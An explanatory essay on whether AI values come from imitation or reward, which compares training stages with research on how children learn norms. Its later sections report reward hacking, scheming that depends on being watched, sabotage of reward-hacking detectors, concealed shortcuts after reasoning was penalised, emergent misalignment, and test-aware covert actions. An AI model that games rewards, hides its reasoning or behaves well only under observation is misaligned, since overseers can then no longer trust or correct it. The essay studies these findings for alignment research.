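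Unlike pretraining, a long episode of reinforcement learning also makes the model deal with the results of its own choices. In pretraining, the writer's text continues in the same way whatever the model predicts. In a long episode, a model that falsely marks a job as urgent might next have to answer a complaint from another user, and the final reward can depend on how that goes. A longer episode can therefore teach the model things that a one-token episode cannot, although Patel is right that one can lengthen the episode gradually from one token to thousands.

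Patel accepts a different objection, that predicting what a person would say isn't the same as finding out what is true. He thinks it matters more whether imitation helps a model learn from the truth later. In his example, DeepMind's AlphaGo began with human games of Go and still became superhuman. AlphaZero later did better without them, though it used much more computing power. Patel says nobody knows how to get a model to solve olympiad problems through reinforcement learning from scratch.

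Patel applies the argument to people as well. Nobody alive today invented the language they speak or the legal system they live under, and he considers this closer to imitation than to reinforcement learning from scratch. But people don't learn their culture by predicting tokens or by pursuing a single well-defined score. He suggests that evolution first made an agent that learns from reward and can choose to imitate, while AI developers made an imitator first and then added reward. This fits Byrnes's view that skateboarders copy the people they admire. Patel's comparison is an analogy, though, and doesn't show whether the order of the stages affects how firmly a learner keeps to a norm.

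### How much computing power each stage uses

The description of models as imitators may no longer fit if developers now use most of their computing power for reinforcement learning. The highest figure for that share comes from Cursor, a coding software company. It puts 85% of the compute for its Composer 2.5 model into "additional training and RL", on top of Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* explains that Cursor first gave Kimi further pretraining on a large collection of code. That pretraining was imitation, so the share for reinforcement learning alone must be lower than 85%.

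The figure also comes from a company that adapted another developer's model for one kind of work, so it is weak evidence about developers that pretrain their own. Public evidence on those developers is limited. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* describes the data on scaling up reinforcement learning as thin, and says the method has probably become much more efficient since OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1 and o3.

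*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports experiments, with models of several sizes, on how to divide a fixed training budget between pretraining and reinforcement learning. When success was measured on a single attempt, it was best to spend nearly all of a small budget on pretraining, because reinforcement learning did badly when it started from a weak model. As the budget grew, the best share for reinforcement learning rose. When a model had 16 attempts at each problem, more pretraining sometimes helped more than the same amount of reinforcement learning.

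*An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) reaches a different conclusion about large budgets. In its mathematical model, pretraining receives the largest share of the budget, while the share for reinforcement learning rises at first and then falls. For a given fine-tuning budget, better pretraining still increases the share that should go to reinforcement learning rather than SFT. Neither result supports the idea that reward simply replaces imitation as training grows.

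The amount of compute used in a training stage is also a poor measure of how much that stage shapes a model's behaviour. *Foom & Doom 2* points out that RLVR uses much of its compute to generate attempts and relatively little to update the weights. GRPO may need eight long solutions to make one comparison, whereas every token in pretraining provides a training signal. A developer could therefore use most of its compute for reinforcement learning and still have a model whose behaviour came largely from human text.

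### Whether RLVR adds abilities or selects among them

Another way to compare the stages is to test what a model can do after RLVR that it couldn't do before. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

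Suppose a pretrained model solves each of two problems in 2% of its attempts. After RLVR, it solves one in 60% of its attempts and never solves the other. With one attempt per problem, its average success rate has risen from 2% to 30%. With 256 attempts at each problem, the original model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model would solve only one.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern with several families of models in mathematics, programming and questions about images. Models trained with RLVR did better with one attempt, but the original models solved more problems when both had many attempts. On the Minerva mathematics test, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. Yue and colleagues concluded that current RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could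 already produce, but often narrows the range of problems it can solve.

Lucky guesses could explain some of the correct answers, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest questions in a set of school mathematics problems. The original model answered 25 of these questions correctly at least once, and gave sound reasoning at least once for 24 of them. The trained model also answered 25, with sound reasoning at least once for 23. Guessing is even harder in programming, where a solution has to pass every test.

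The same study found that distillation, a form of imitation in which a model learns from the output of a stronger one, does add new patterns of reasoning. On this account, a model learns new things by copying, and reward brings out what it has already learned, much as in Bandura's Bobo doll experiment.

Two later papers support Yue and colleagues. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a project in which the original model solved 20 of 30 problems within 64 attempts and the trained model solved 19. The trained model solved none of the ten problems that the original had failed. The team therefore cancelled a longer training run, though it cautions that 30 problems is a small sample and that it didn't test a different recipe designed for prolonged training. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) examined models' internals and concluded that RLVR changed their final output probabilities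 but did not reshape how they represent errors in arithmetic.

However, making a model's most likely answers even more likely doesn't seem to be enough. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen3-4B-Base with a version trained by GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, without any supervised fine-tuning. On 120 problems from the AIME, a US mathematics competition, reinforcement learning raised the single-attempt success rate from 10.0% to 19.3%. The researchers then tried to get the same improvement from the original model without training it.

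The researchers first used a sampling method that favours whole answers with a high probability under the original model. It helped on an easier test but gave no consistent gain on the AIME. They then generated text with the original model, but used the trained model's choice of next token wherever the two models' top choices differed. This happened at about 4% of positions, and the original model supplied the rest. Success rose to 18.4%, which recovered 90.5% of the gain from reinforcement learning.

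The trained model nearly always began with "Alright", and making the original model begin with that word was enough to raise success to 13.2%. The trained model's later choices mattered more. When the researchers kept that opening but used the original model's most probable token wherever the two models disagreed, success reached only 14.7%. So the trained model was making a few choices that the original would usually not have made, and each could change the rest of the answer. The combination wrote answers almost twice as long as the original model's.

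These results weaken one of Byrnes's arguments. In a footnote to *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, he cites several papers that play down the role of RLVR, including Yue and colleagues' study and the one that introduced this sampling method. On the easier test, the trained models remained about 8 to 12 percentage points ahead of the sampling method. But Zhang and colleagues' experiment doesn't show that RLVR teaches a model to reason from scratch, because nearly all the text still came from the pretrained model.

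Some evidence suggests that reinforcement learning can add abilities. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, reviews an experiment by Yuan and colleagues (2025), who taught models separate operations, comparable to reversing a word and deleting its vowels, but never showed them how to combine them. Reinforcement learning then taught the models to combine the operations, and the skill carried over to new settings. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) also argues that RLVR creates new abilities, by making each small step more reliable until a long solution becomes possible.

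This effect can be large. If a solution needs 20 steps and the model gets each right 60% of the time, it completes the solution about once in 27,000 attempts. If it gets each step right 90% of the time, it succeeds in about 12% of attempts. Someone who gave the less reliable model only 256 attempts would probably never see the solution, so the ability would look new once the model improved. A million attempts would show that the model already had the ability but rarely succeeded. Part of the dispute is therefore about how rare a behaviour must be to count as absent.

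Qu argues that the answer depends on what the model can do before reinforcement learning begins. If the model sometimes produces complete solutions, training can make them more common. If it can do every step but never combines them, ordinary reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) may have nothing to reward. If it can't do the steps, it probably needs more imitation first. Qu tested part of this with three small language models. Some could perform every step reliably but didn't improve, because no complete solution appeared during training. After they were trained on a modest number of demonstrations showing how to combine the steps, reinforcement learning produced substantial gains.

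*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) identifies the same obstacle. A model fails every attempt at the problems that most require new reasoning, so it needs some outside structure before it can learn from the reward. This agrees with Patel's claim that reinforcement learning needs a good starting point. Norms could present a similar problem. If a model never waits in a queue, a reward for waiting cannot reinforce that behavior, but one demonstration could introduce it.

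Most of these experiments tested fairly small open models on mathematics or code. They are good evidence that reward builds on imitation in such models, but weaker evidence about the largest commercial models. A commenter on Byrnes's 2026 post objected that the growing share of reinforcement learning in training makes older papers less relevant.

### Counting the bits

Byrnes's figure of 99% for imitation is based partly on a "somewhat-made-up example" in *Foom & Doom 2* about a difficult mathematical proof. In the example, an untrained model might produce a correct proof with probability 10⁻⁵⁰. The probability rises to 0.1% after pretraining, 1% after reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback, and 30% after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

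He describes the result in bits, where each doubling of the probability counts as one bit.

| Stage | Increase in probability | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 10⁻⁵⁰ to 0.1% | log₂(10⁴⁷) ≈ 156.1 |
| RLHF or AI feedback | 0.1% to 1% | log₂(10) ≈ 3.3 |
| RLVR | 1% to 30% | log₂(30) ≈ 4.9 |

On Byrnes's own figures, pretraining supplies about 156 of the 164 bits and the later stages about 8, so imitation accounts for 95%, not 99%. The difference hardly matters to his argument, since the figures were guesses. But the percentage depends heavily on his first guess, the probability before training, which would have to be about 10⁻²⁴⁸ for imitation to account for 99%.

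It could easily be lower than that. A model that chose at random from 100,000 tokens would write a particular 1,000-token proof with probability 10⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰, and pretraining would supply about 99.95% of the bits. If the model only had to choose between "yes" and "no", it would be right half the time before training, so all the training stages together could supply at most one bit. Pretraining's share therefore depends heavily on the length of the answer.

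The same figures can support the opposite conclusion. RLVR raises the success rate from 1% to 30%, so someone who counted successful proofs instead of bits would credit it with 29 of every 30 successes. The stages multiply each other's effects, so no single percentage can divide the credit fairly. The count of bits does explain why a developer couldn't skip pretraining, since without it the model would never write a correct proof for RLVR to reward.

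Bits are even less useful for deciding which stage gave a model its disposition. A model that falsely marks its job as urgent and one that waits must both be able to interpret the instructions, write valid commands and recognize a queue. Nearly all the bits go to these shared abilities, and the choice between waiting and falsely claiming urgency takes only a few more. If RLVR raised the rate of false claims from 10% to 90%, the model would go from usually waiting to usually cheating, but the change would add only log₂(9) ≈ 3.2 bits, about 2% of the total in Byrnes's example.

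Anthropic's log-in case suggests that training can have effects of this kind. Fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples can also make a model behave badly in unrelated situations, an effect called emergent misalignment.

A count of bits also describes only one output in one situation, while a disposition covers many situations. Two models might both wait their turn 99% of the time during testing, and so have the same count, even if one would push in as soon as it had reason to think nobody would find out.

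### Which stage a model's values come from

Aydin and colleagues and Byrnes both trace a model's first values to pretraining, though Byrnes thinks RLVR can erode them. He also argues that RLHF cannot change a model much, partly because developers often penalise it for moving far from where it started. The experiments in the disputes over SFT and RLVR don't settle these questions about values, because they measured whether models solved problems, not how they treated people.

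Research on reasoning habits is a partial guide. Qu describes work by Zhao and colleagues (2025), who varied the mix of pretraining text and found that reinforcement learning then concentrated on patterns the mix had already established. Gandhi and colleagues (2025), whom Qu also discusses, found that models that lacked habits such as checking their work and going back after a mistake improved less under the same reinforcement learning. Further pretraining on text rich in these habits led to much larger gains.

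If values work the same way, neither stage alone determines them. A reward for finishing tasks might make one model more patient and another more dishonest, depending on what each had learned to do when it was stuck. But values may not survive reinforcement learning as well as useful habits do, because a habit like checking its work usually helps a model earn the reward, while honesty sometimes prevents it from doing so.

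Researchers could test this by giving the same situations to copies of a model saved at the end of each training stage. One suitable situation would be a shared computer with a long queue, as long as the model sometimes had reason to think that nobody would check its claims. The copy from the end of pretraining would be the hardest to interpret because it may not have one set of values to measure. It can continue a text as a patient clerk or a cheat, depending on how the text begins. SFT and RLHF make one of these characters the usual one. A model's stated values could therefore first appear in these later stages even if everything it knows about patience came from human text.

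## What the reward measures

Developers who want a model to wait its turn have to decide what to reward, as do parents who want the same of a child. On the shared computer, the reward might depend on when a job finishes or on whether a checker catches a false claim of urgency. In the bakery, an adult might respond to where the girl stands, why she stands there, or how the man she pushed past feels. If such choices shape a learner's disposition, two learners trained by reward could turn out very differently, and whether a learner imitates or is trained by reward would matter less than people usually assume.

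### Rewards that respond only to conduct

Byrnes traces much of the difference between people and AI to reward design. In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), he calls a reward "behaviorist" if it depends only on the learner's visible actions and the state of the world. He takes the name from a school of psychology that studied outward behaviour and set aside thoughts and feelings. A game score is behaviorist, and so is the reward in RLHF, because the reward model receives only the text that the language model wrote.

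Byrnes objects that such a reward cannot separate a penalty for breaking a rule from a penalty for getting caught. Suppose the girl gets 0.5 from waiting, 1 from pushing in when nobody notices, and −1 from pushing in when somebody does. If adults watch half the time, she averages 0.5 by always waiting, 0 by always pushing in, and 0.75 by pushing in only when nobody is watching. If adults watch 90% of the time, pushing in only when nobody is watching still averages 0.55, slightly more than always waiting.

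The result depends on whether she can tell when she is being watched. If she can't, and adults are watching 90% of the time, pushing in is worth −0.8 on average, so she does best by waiting. Byrnes expects a capable AI to be able to tell. He also doubts that a simple rule such as "follow the rules" would win out over one with an exception for unobserved cases, since game-playing systems already learn rules with exceptions. In his example, touching a ghost in Pac-Man is bad unless it has turned blue.

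One remedy is to stage fake opportunities to misbehave, known as honeypots, and penalise the model whenever it takes one. Byrnes thinks this would mostly teach the model to recognise honeypots. He compares the model to a prisoner whom guards have caught and punished several times for trying to escape. If a riot later left the guards dead and the gate open, nobody would expect him to stay in his cell.

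The comparison assumes that the learner already wants what the rule forbids. Before anyone punished him, the prisoner already wanted to leave, and punishment didn't remove that wish. A model that mostly imitated honest people in pretraining may have no such wish. Byrnes accepts something like this for current models, and his argument is mainly about future AI whose abilities come overwhelmingly from reinforcement learning. He also concedes that the argument isn't conclusive, because reinforcement learning doesn't always find the policy with the highest reward.

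An AI can also earn reward for measured results without producing the result the person wanted. Sutton and his fellow computer scientist David Silver had suggested that an AI could help someone get fit by earning reward for measurements such as heart rate, sleep and steps. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes points out that the AI could raise the step count by attaching the person's tracker to a paint shaker, which wouldn't make the person any fitter.

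### Approval that a person only imagines

Byrnes thinks people have a reward that responds to their thoughts as well as their conduct. He calls it Approval Reward and describes it in *Social drives 2*. It is strongest when a person is paying attention to someone she likes or admires, who is also paying attention to her. She feels good if he seems pleased with her and bad if he seems displeased. The reaction then spreads to similar situations, including ones in which he is absent and she only imagines what he would think.

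In the bakery example, suppose imagining her grandmother's disapproval lowers the value of pushing in by 0.6, whether or not anybody is watching. Pushing in unnoticed is now worth 0.4, less than the 0.5 she gets from waiting, so she has a reason to wait even in an empty shop with a distracted shopkeeper.

Byrnes thinks the same mechanism produces pride. When the girl thinks of herself as someone who waits her turn, she also faintly imagines how others would see her. If the people she admires value patience, the thought is pleasant, and she comes to regard patience as part of who she is. His example is someone who likes both reading in bed and walking alone. If her friends admire studious people, she will treat reading as what she really wants and blame her walks on restlessness, but she will do the reverse if they admire the outdoors.

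He argues that a hidden reward button would not have this effect. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, he imagines secretly pressing such a button whenever a robot follows a rule. He expects the robot to end up wanting to be noticed following rules, with no pride in the rules themselves. The button and a mother's smile might reward the same actions, but the child's brain can also generate reward from her own thoughts about those actions.

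Approval Reward doesn't guarantee good norms, because it depends on whom a person admires. Byrnes notes that 13-year-olds readily pick up norms from 17-year-olds and ignore those of 40-year-olds. It also doesn't obviously explain why people enforce norms. A commenter on his post pointed out that criticising a queue-jumper earns approval only if onlookers already take criticism as a sign of good values, so something else must have started the practice. Byrnes replied that people get angry at anyone who makes their own lives worse, and that observers learn to read anger as a sign of what someone values. A person can then show that she values queueing by getting angry at queue-jumpers.

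### What is known about the mechanism

Little of this is established neuroscience. Byrnes sets out the mechanism in a preprint, *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), and describes it there as a sketch. He starts from his claim that areas such as the cortex learn everything from scratch, while the hypothalamus and brainstem contain innate reactions. If so, the brain needs some way to connect a learned concept, such as being insulted, to the right innate reaction, and he combines findings about several brain areas to suggest one.

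The circuit is hypothetical. Byrnes thinks certain groups of neurons classify people as friends or enemies, but he says in the comments on *Social drives 2* that, as far as he knows, these groups are "not yet known to science". He proposes them by analogy with hunger. One group of neurons is active when an animal is hungry, a neighbouring group is active when it is full, and each group suppresses the other.

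Better evidence supports the broader idea that people find it rewarding to follow norms. FeldmanHall and colleagues review studies in which complying with norms such as fairness and trust engaged brain regions that process reward. But they explain this through reciprocity, the expectation that others will treat us as we treat them. Activity in a reward region can't show whether a person was imagining an admired friend, expecting a favour in return, or enjoying someone else's happiness.

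Economic games offer some evidence about norms that nobody enforces. In the dictator game, one player divides a sum of money and the other has to accept the result. FeldmanHall and colleagues report that players give away about 28% on average. They also cite evidence that people make fairer offers when others might find out about unfair ones. So observation affects how closely people follow the norm, but many follow it to some extent even when the recipient cannot punish them.

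Byrnes is unsure how long imagined approval can last without real approval. He compares the feeling to anxiety about a giant spider in a sealed box, which persists even when you know the spider can't get out. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he stages a debate between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist says that Byrnes avoids lying because he imagines getting caught, and that this would stop deterring an AI powerful enough to be sure of escaping detection. The optimist replies that people also care how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character, even though they don't expect either to catch them.

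In the bakery example, the disagreement is about whether the 0.6 lasts. If years of pushing in unnoticed reduced it to 0.3, pushing in would be worth 0.7, and the girl would stop waiting whenever she was sure of getting away with it. On the pessimist's view, Approval Reward looks more like a behaviorist reward that reflects a long history of past consequences.

### Threats and forbidden toys

Experiments with forbidden toys come close to testing whether the reason for obeying matters, because they compare children who behaved the same way after different threats. In an early version, an adult told preschoolers not to play with an attractive toy and threatened them either mildly or severely. None of them played with it while he was out of the room. According to the textbook chapter *Changing Attitudes by Changing Behavior*, the mildly threatened children later liked the toy less than they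 had at the start, and less than the severely threatened children did.

The psychologist Jonathan Freedman then tested whether the effect would last, in *Long-term behavioral effects of cognitive dissonance* (1965). He forbade boys of about seven to ten to play with a toy robot and left them alone with it. He told some only that playing with it was wrong, and others that he would be very angry if they did and would have to do something about it. Almost all obeyed. Several weeks later, a different adult gave the boys a chance to play with the same toys, without repeating the ban. Boys who had obeyed the severe threat were more than twice as likely to play with the robot as those who had obeyed the mild one.

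A reward based only on conduct doesn't easily explain this. The boys he compared had all left the robot alone, and nobody had punished them, so the consequences of their behaviour had been the same. But the adult had given them different reasons to obey, and the boys in the severe group no longer had theirs once the angry adult was gone.

Freedman explained the result by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting thoughts. A boy who gives up an attractive toy after a mild threat has no obvious outside reason to do so, and may resolve the conflict by deciding that he doesn't want the toy or that playing with it is wrong. A simpler explanation is that the severe threat drew the boys' attention to the adult, while the mild one drew it to the rule. Either explanation would fit Byrnes's distinction between avoiding punishment and caring about a norm, but neither requires Approval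 Reward.

*Cognitive Dissonance*, by Buttlar, Solovjeva and colleagues, describes a 2024 replication that cast doubt on dissonance theory, with almost 5,000 participants from 19 countries. Students wrote essays in favour of higher tuition fees, which they opposed. The theory predicted that those who felt free to refuse would change their minds more than those told to write. Both groups shifted by about one point on a nine-point scale, with a negligible difference between them. Students who wrote about a neutral topic changed less, so arguing for a position did affect attitudes, but feeling free to refuse did not seem to increase the effect.

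The replication team calls its result a "(mostly) failed replication". Sleegers et al. (2024), in *When Replication Fails*, say that several conclusions are possible. One reanalysis found that students who felt they had more choice changed their attitudes more, whichever group they were in, but the replication team notes that its critics offered such explanations only after seeing the results. The project did not test Freedman's finding, because it did not involve forbidding children a toy. That finding still rests on a fairly small experiment from the 1960s, and the theory behind it has weakened.

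### Rewards that make children less willing

Rewards can also give children a reason to act that later disappears. Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett tested this in *Undermining Children's Intrinsic Interest with Extrinsic Reward* (1973) with preschoolers who already liked drawing with felt-tip pens. They promised some of the children a certificate for drawing, gave others the same certificate as a surprise, and gave the rest nothing. One to two weeks later, the children could draw or do something else, and nobody offered a certificate. Those who had been promised a certificate spent about 9% of their time drawing, compared with 17% for those given nothing and 18% for those given a surprise certificate.

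The surprise group received the same reward for the same behaviour, but its members hadn't known about the certificate while they were drawing, so it couldn't have been their reason for drawing. This suggests that the promise, rather than the certificate alone, reduced the children's interest.

*Extrinsic Rewards Undermine Altruistic Tendencies in 20-Month-Olds* (Warneken and Tomasello, 2008) looked for the same effect in helping. An adult at a desk dropped things such as pens and paper balls, then reached for them without success. When children handed one back, she gave some of them a cube for a machine that made a jingling sound, saying, "For this, you get a cube." She thanked and praised others, and carried on working with the rest. After a child had helped five times, the adult stopped giving cubes or praise, and an assistant put a musical toy on the other side of the room so that the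 child had to stop playing to help.

The 12 children who had received cubes now helped on 53% of trials, compared with 81% for the 12 who had received praise and 89% for the 12 who had received neither. Only two of the 36 children stopped helping altogether, both from the cube group.

The rule for learning from reward wrongly predicts that, once the cubes stop, children who received them will help at least as much as children who never did. Suppose every child starts by expecting a reward of 0.5 from helping, because she likes it, and a cube raises the reward to 1. With a learning rate of 0.25, her expectation reaches about 0.88 after five cubes. When the cubes stop, it falls back towards 0.5 but never drops below it. The result makes more sense if the cubes turned a favour into a trade and the adult then stopped giving them. The rule could also fit the result if disappointment were unpleasant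 in itself, which the experiment can't rule out.

Ulber, Hamann and Tomasello (2016), in *Extrinsic Rewards Diminish Costly Sharing in 3-Year-Olds*, found a similar effect in a study of 96 children. Those who had earlier received a material reward for sharing equally were less willing to give up some of their own resources to make a division fair. Praise didn't reduce sharing. Zapata Ramírez (2024), in the student thesis *Las recompensas extrínsecas y las tendencias altruistas*, repeated the helping experiment with 51 four-year-olds in Medellín, Colombia, and found that none of the rewarded children stopped helping. Most of the rewarded toddlers in the original study hadn't stopped either, so this isn't clearly a failed replication. That depends on whether the rewarded children in Medellín helped less often.

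Zapata Ramírez also describes an experiment by Fabes and colleagues (1989), in which rewards reduced later helping mainly among children whose mothers approved of using rewards. These children were of school age, so they had years to learn what a reward from an adult usually means. The toddlers in Warneken and Tomasello's study had much less time to learn this, so their parents' habits are less likely to explain the whole effect.

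Meta-analyses, which combine many experiments, suggest that the effect is real but limited. Deci, Koestner and Ryan (1999) combined 128 studies in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Experiments Examining the Effects of Extrinsic Rewards on Intrinsic Motivation*. Rewards for doing a task, for finishing it and for doing it well all reduced people's later willingness to do it freely, by 0.28 to 0.40 standard deviations. Praise and other positive feedback increased willingness by 0.33 standard deviations, though it helped children less than college students. Cameron, Banko and Pierce (2001) viewed rewards more favourably in *Pervasive Negative Effects of Rewards on Intrinsic Motivation*. They found that rewards increased motivation for dull tasks, and that the effect on interesting tasks depended on how people had to earn the rewards.

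Few children enjoy queueing the way they enjoy drawing, so a sticker for waiting patiently may have little interest to undermine. Warneken and Tomasello similarly say that material rewards might be useful when a child has little inclination to help. Rewards seem most likely to backfire when a child already values what the adult is rewarding.

### Helping that nobody sees

Children do not seem to need approval to start helping. *Toddlers Help Anonymously* (2016) describes earlier research in which toddlers helped whether or not anyone encouraged, watched or thanked them. The paper contrasts them with preschoolers and adults, whose helping does depend on these things. In one experiment, children of about two helped an adult who was facing away and didn't know she needed help.

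Byrnes can explain early helping through another proposed drive, Sympathy Reward, which makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy. But then concern about approval would come later and add to an existing motive. Some norms may also be more secure than others. Sympathy can support a norm against hurting people, but nobody suffers much if a child stands on the wrong side of an empty shop, so norms of that kind may depend mostly on approval.

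### Punishment, lying and explanations

If punishment teaches children to avoid getting caught, harsher punishment should make them more likely to lie. In *A Punitive Environment Fosters Children's Dishonesty* (2011), Victoria Talwar and Kang Lee compared two West African preschools. Teachers at one school used physical punishment, such as hitting children with a stick, and teachers at the other used milder methods such as scolding. An experimenter asked 84 three- and four-year-olds, one at a time, not to peek at a toy, and then left the room. Most children at both schools peeked. When the experimenter asked about it, nearly all the peekers at the punitive school lied, but significantly fewer did at the other. The children at the punitive school were also better at keeping up the lie when she asked what the toy might be.

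This is close to what Byrnes predicts. Pupils at the harsher school were no better at resisting temptation, but they hid their peeking more often and more skilfully. However, Talwar and Lee could not assign children to schools at random, and parents who chose the punitive school may also have punished their children harshly at home. The result is therefore better evidence for a link between concealment and punishment in general than for an effect of one school's rules.

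Parents can also respond to a child's misbehaviour by explaining its effect on others. The psychologist Martin Hoffman called this induction and contrasted it with power assertion, which includes physical punishment, threats and taking away privileges. In *Parent Discipline and the Child's Moral Development* (1967), he and Herbert Saltzstein compared parents' methods of discipline with signs of conscience in seventh-graders, such as guilt after doing wrong. Children tended to have a stronger conscience if their mothers often used induction, and a weaker one if their mothers relied on power assertion. The pattern was much clearer in middle-class families than in working-class ones.

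Hoffman thought that an explanation directs a child's attention to the person she has harmed, while a threat directs it to what will happen to her. In the bakery, "He's been waiting longer than you and now he's upset" gives the girl a reason that applies whenever someone else is waiting, but "Do that again and we're going home" gives her one that applies only when her father is there.

The evidence is weaker than the argument because the researchers didn't choose which parents would explain. Some children respond well to reasons, and their parents may explain more because it works. Parents also combine the methods, and Hoffman thought a child often needs some pressure before she will stop and listen. His findings therefore don't show that explanation works without any reward or punishment.

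### Reward as a message

In all these experiments, a reward or punishment also gave the child information about what the adult wanted. Mark Ho and colleagues (2019) studied this from the adult's side in *People Teach with Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*. They asked people to train simple simulated learners, for example by rewarding or punishing a virtual dog as it moved towards a door. They wanted to know whether people chose rewards suited to a learner that simply maximises reward or to one that tries to work out what the teacher means.

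Across three sets of experiments, people mostly did the second. They often rewarded the learner for correcting a mistake, which is a natural way to say "that's better" but can create a loop. If a parent scolds a child for leaving the queue (−1) and praises her warmly for going back (+2), she gains 1 point each time she leaves and returns, and nothing for standing still. A learner that only maximised reward would keep leaving and returning, while a child who understands the praise will stay in the queue.

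So the same reward can teach different things depending on how the learner interprets it. Ho and colleagues tested teachers, not children, but their result may help to explain the earlier findings. A child promised a certificate may infer that drawing is work, and a child given a severe threat may infer that the adult's anger is the reason to leave the robot alone. Parents can give inconsistent rewards without doing much harm because children usually look for the intention behind them. AI developers who write rewards as if the model would understand what they meant may get a model that behaves more like the child who walks in and out of the queue.

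### The same behaviour in a different frame

AI models can also learn different things from the same conduct. Jan Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for coding help and the assistant supplied code with security flaws without disclosing them. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these questions, about 20% of its answers were harmful or hostile to people, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

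In a control experiment, the assistant's code was just as insecure, but the user had asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a class on computer security. The model trained on these examples did not become broadly misaligned. It had learned to write the same kind of code as the first model, but by imitating someone helping with a lesson rather than someone who secretly harms users.

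This training used supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which involves no reward. Reward design therefore can't fully explain why some training spreads to other behaviour, because a demonstration also suggests what kind of person would act that way. This counts against the view that imitation is safe by nature. It also weakens the claim that AI learns only the behaviour that scores well, since the model learned something from the purpose of the request as well as from the code.

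Anthropic found a similar effect with reward in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). The researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real tasks they knew were vulnerable to cheating. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same time it began to misbehave in situations where nobody had rewarded it for doing so. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

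Ordinary RLHF only partly corrected the model's misalignment. The model behaved well in conversations like those used in that training, but remained misaligned in longer tasks where it acted on its own. This resembles the policy of waiting only while somebody is watching, although the model may instead have failed to apply what it learned in conversations to the longer tasks.

The researchers got much better results when they added an instruction during reinforcement learning telling the model that cheating was acceptable in these tasks. In one version, they explained that cheating would help them understand the training environments. The model still cheated in nearly every case, and the reward still favoured cheating, but the spread to other kinds of misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. Anthropic calls this method inoculation prompting.

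The reward measured the same thing with and without the instruction, so Byrnes's distinction between behaviorist and other rewards can't explain the difference. A more likely explanation is that a model that cheats against its instructions becomes more like the dishonest people in its training text, whereas one that cheats with permission can remain an obedient assistant. Similarly, a person who bluffs in poker doesn't usually conclude that she is a liar. Permission limits what else the model learns from cheating, but it doesn't teach the model to do the task honestly.

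### Penalising written reasoning

An obvious response to Byrnes's complaint that behaviorist rewards ignore thoughts is to reward a model for its thoughts as well. This seems possible with the many language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was applied by mistake to the model's written reasoning. The shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

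Anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought the training had worked. Google cites the result as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes while reasoning. The children at Talwar and Lee's punitive school also concealed more, but they had broken a rule and chosen to deny it, while the model may have stopped writing certain sentences without anything like a decision to deceive.

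The case also shows that a penalty on thoughts would need to act on the thoughts themselves to work, because training can change a model's written reasoning without changing whatever leads to the shortcut. In Byrnes's proposal, the brain's reward system responds directly to a person's thoughts, so she can't get the reward just by describing them differently. Even that might not be enough, since Byrnes counts curiosity as a reward that isn't behaviorist and thinks it would make an AI harder to align.

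### Training on reasons and principles

Developers can include reasons in training, much as the parents in Hoffman's work explained the effects of misbehaviour. Anthropic takes this approach in *Claude's new constitution*, which says the company prefers to explain why it wants certain behaviour rather than only specify it. It gives the example of a model trained always to recommend professional help when someone raises an emotional topic, even when this isn't in the person's interest. The model might learn that it is the kind of assistant that cares more about protecting itself than about helping. This prediction about how training generalises fits Betley and colleagues' results, but the document doesn't test it.

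Bronson Schoen and colleagues (2025) tested a related method in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained two OpenAI models to consider written principles against deception before acting, and measured how often the models took covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information. For one of the models, o3, the rate fell from 13% to 0.4%, including in situations unlike those used in training.

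The models also recognised more often that they were being tested, which accounted for part of the improvement. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers changed the models' reasoning to make them more aware of a test, and more common when they made them less aware. So the training seems to have taught some mixture of following the principles and behaving well under observation. Freedman avoided this problem by having a different adult run the second session weeks later, but the purpose of a test is harder to hide from a model trained on a great deal of text about how researchers test AI.

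### How close the parallels are

In both children and models, the reason given for an action can affect what the learner does later, even when the action and its consequences are the same. Almost all the boys in Freedman's study left the robot alone, whichever threat they had heard, and Anthropic's models cheated with or without permission. Their behaviour during training didn't reveal how they were disposed to act later.

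The mechanisms are probably very different. A toddler may help because another person's trouble bothers her, and Byrnes thinks an older child also feels something like her grandmother's disapproval. Models have no known innate social drives. Byrnes says nobody yet knows how to write Approval Reward into an AI's reward function, and that its details are unclear even in humans.

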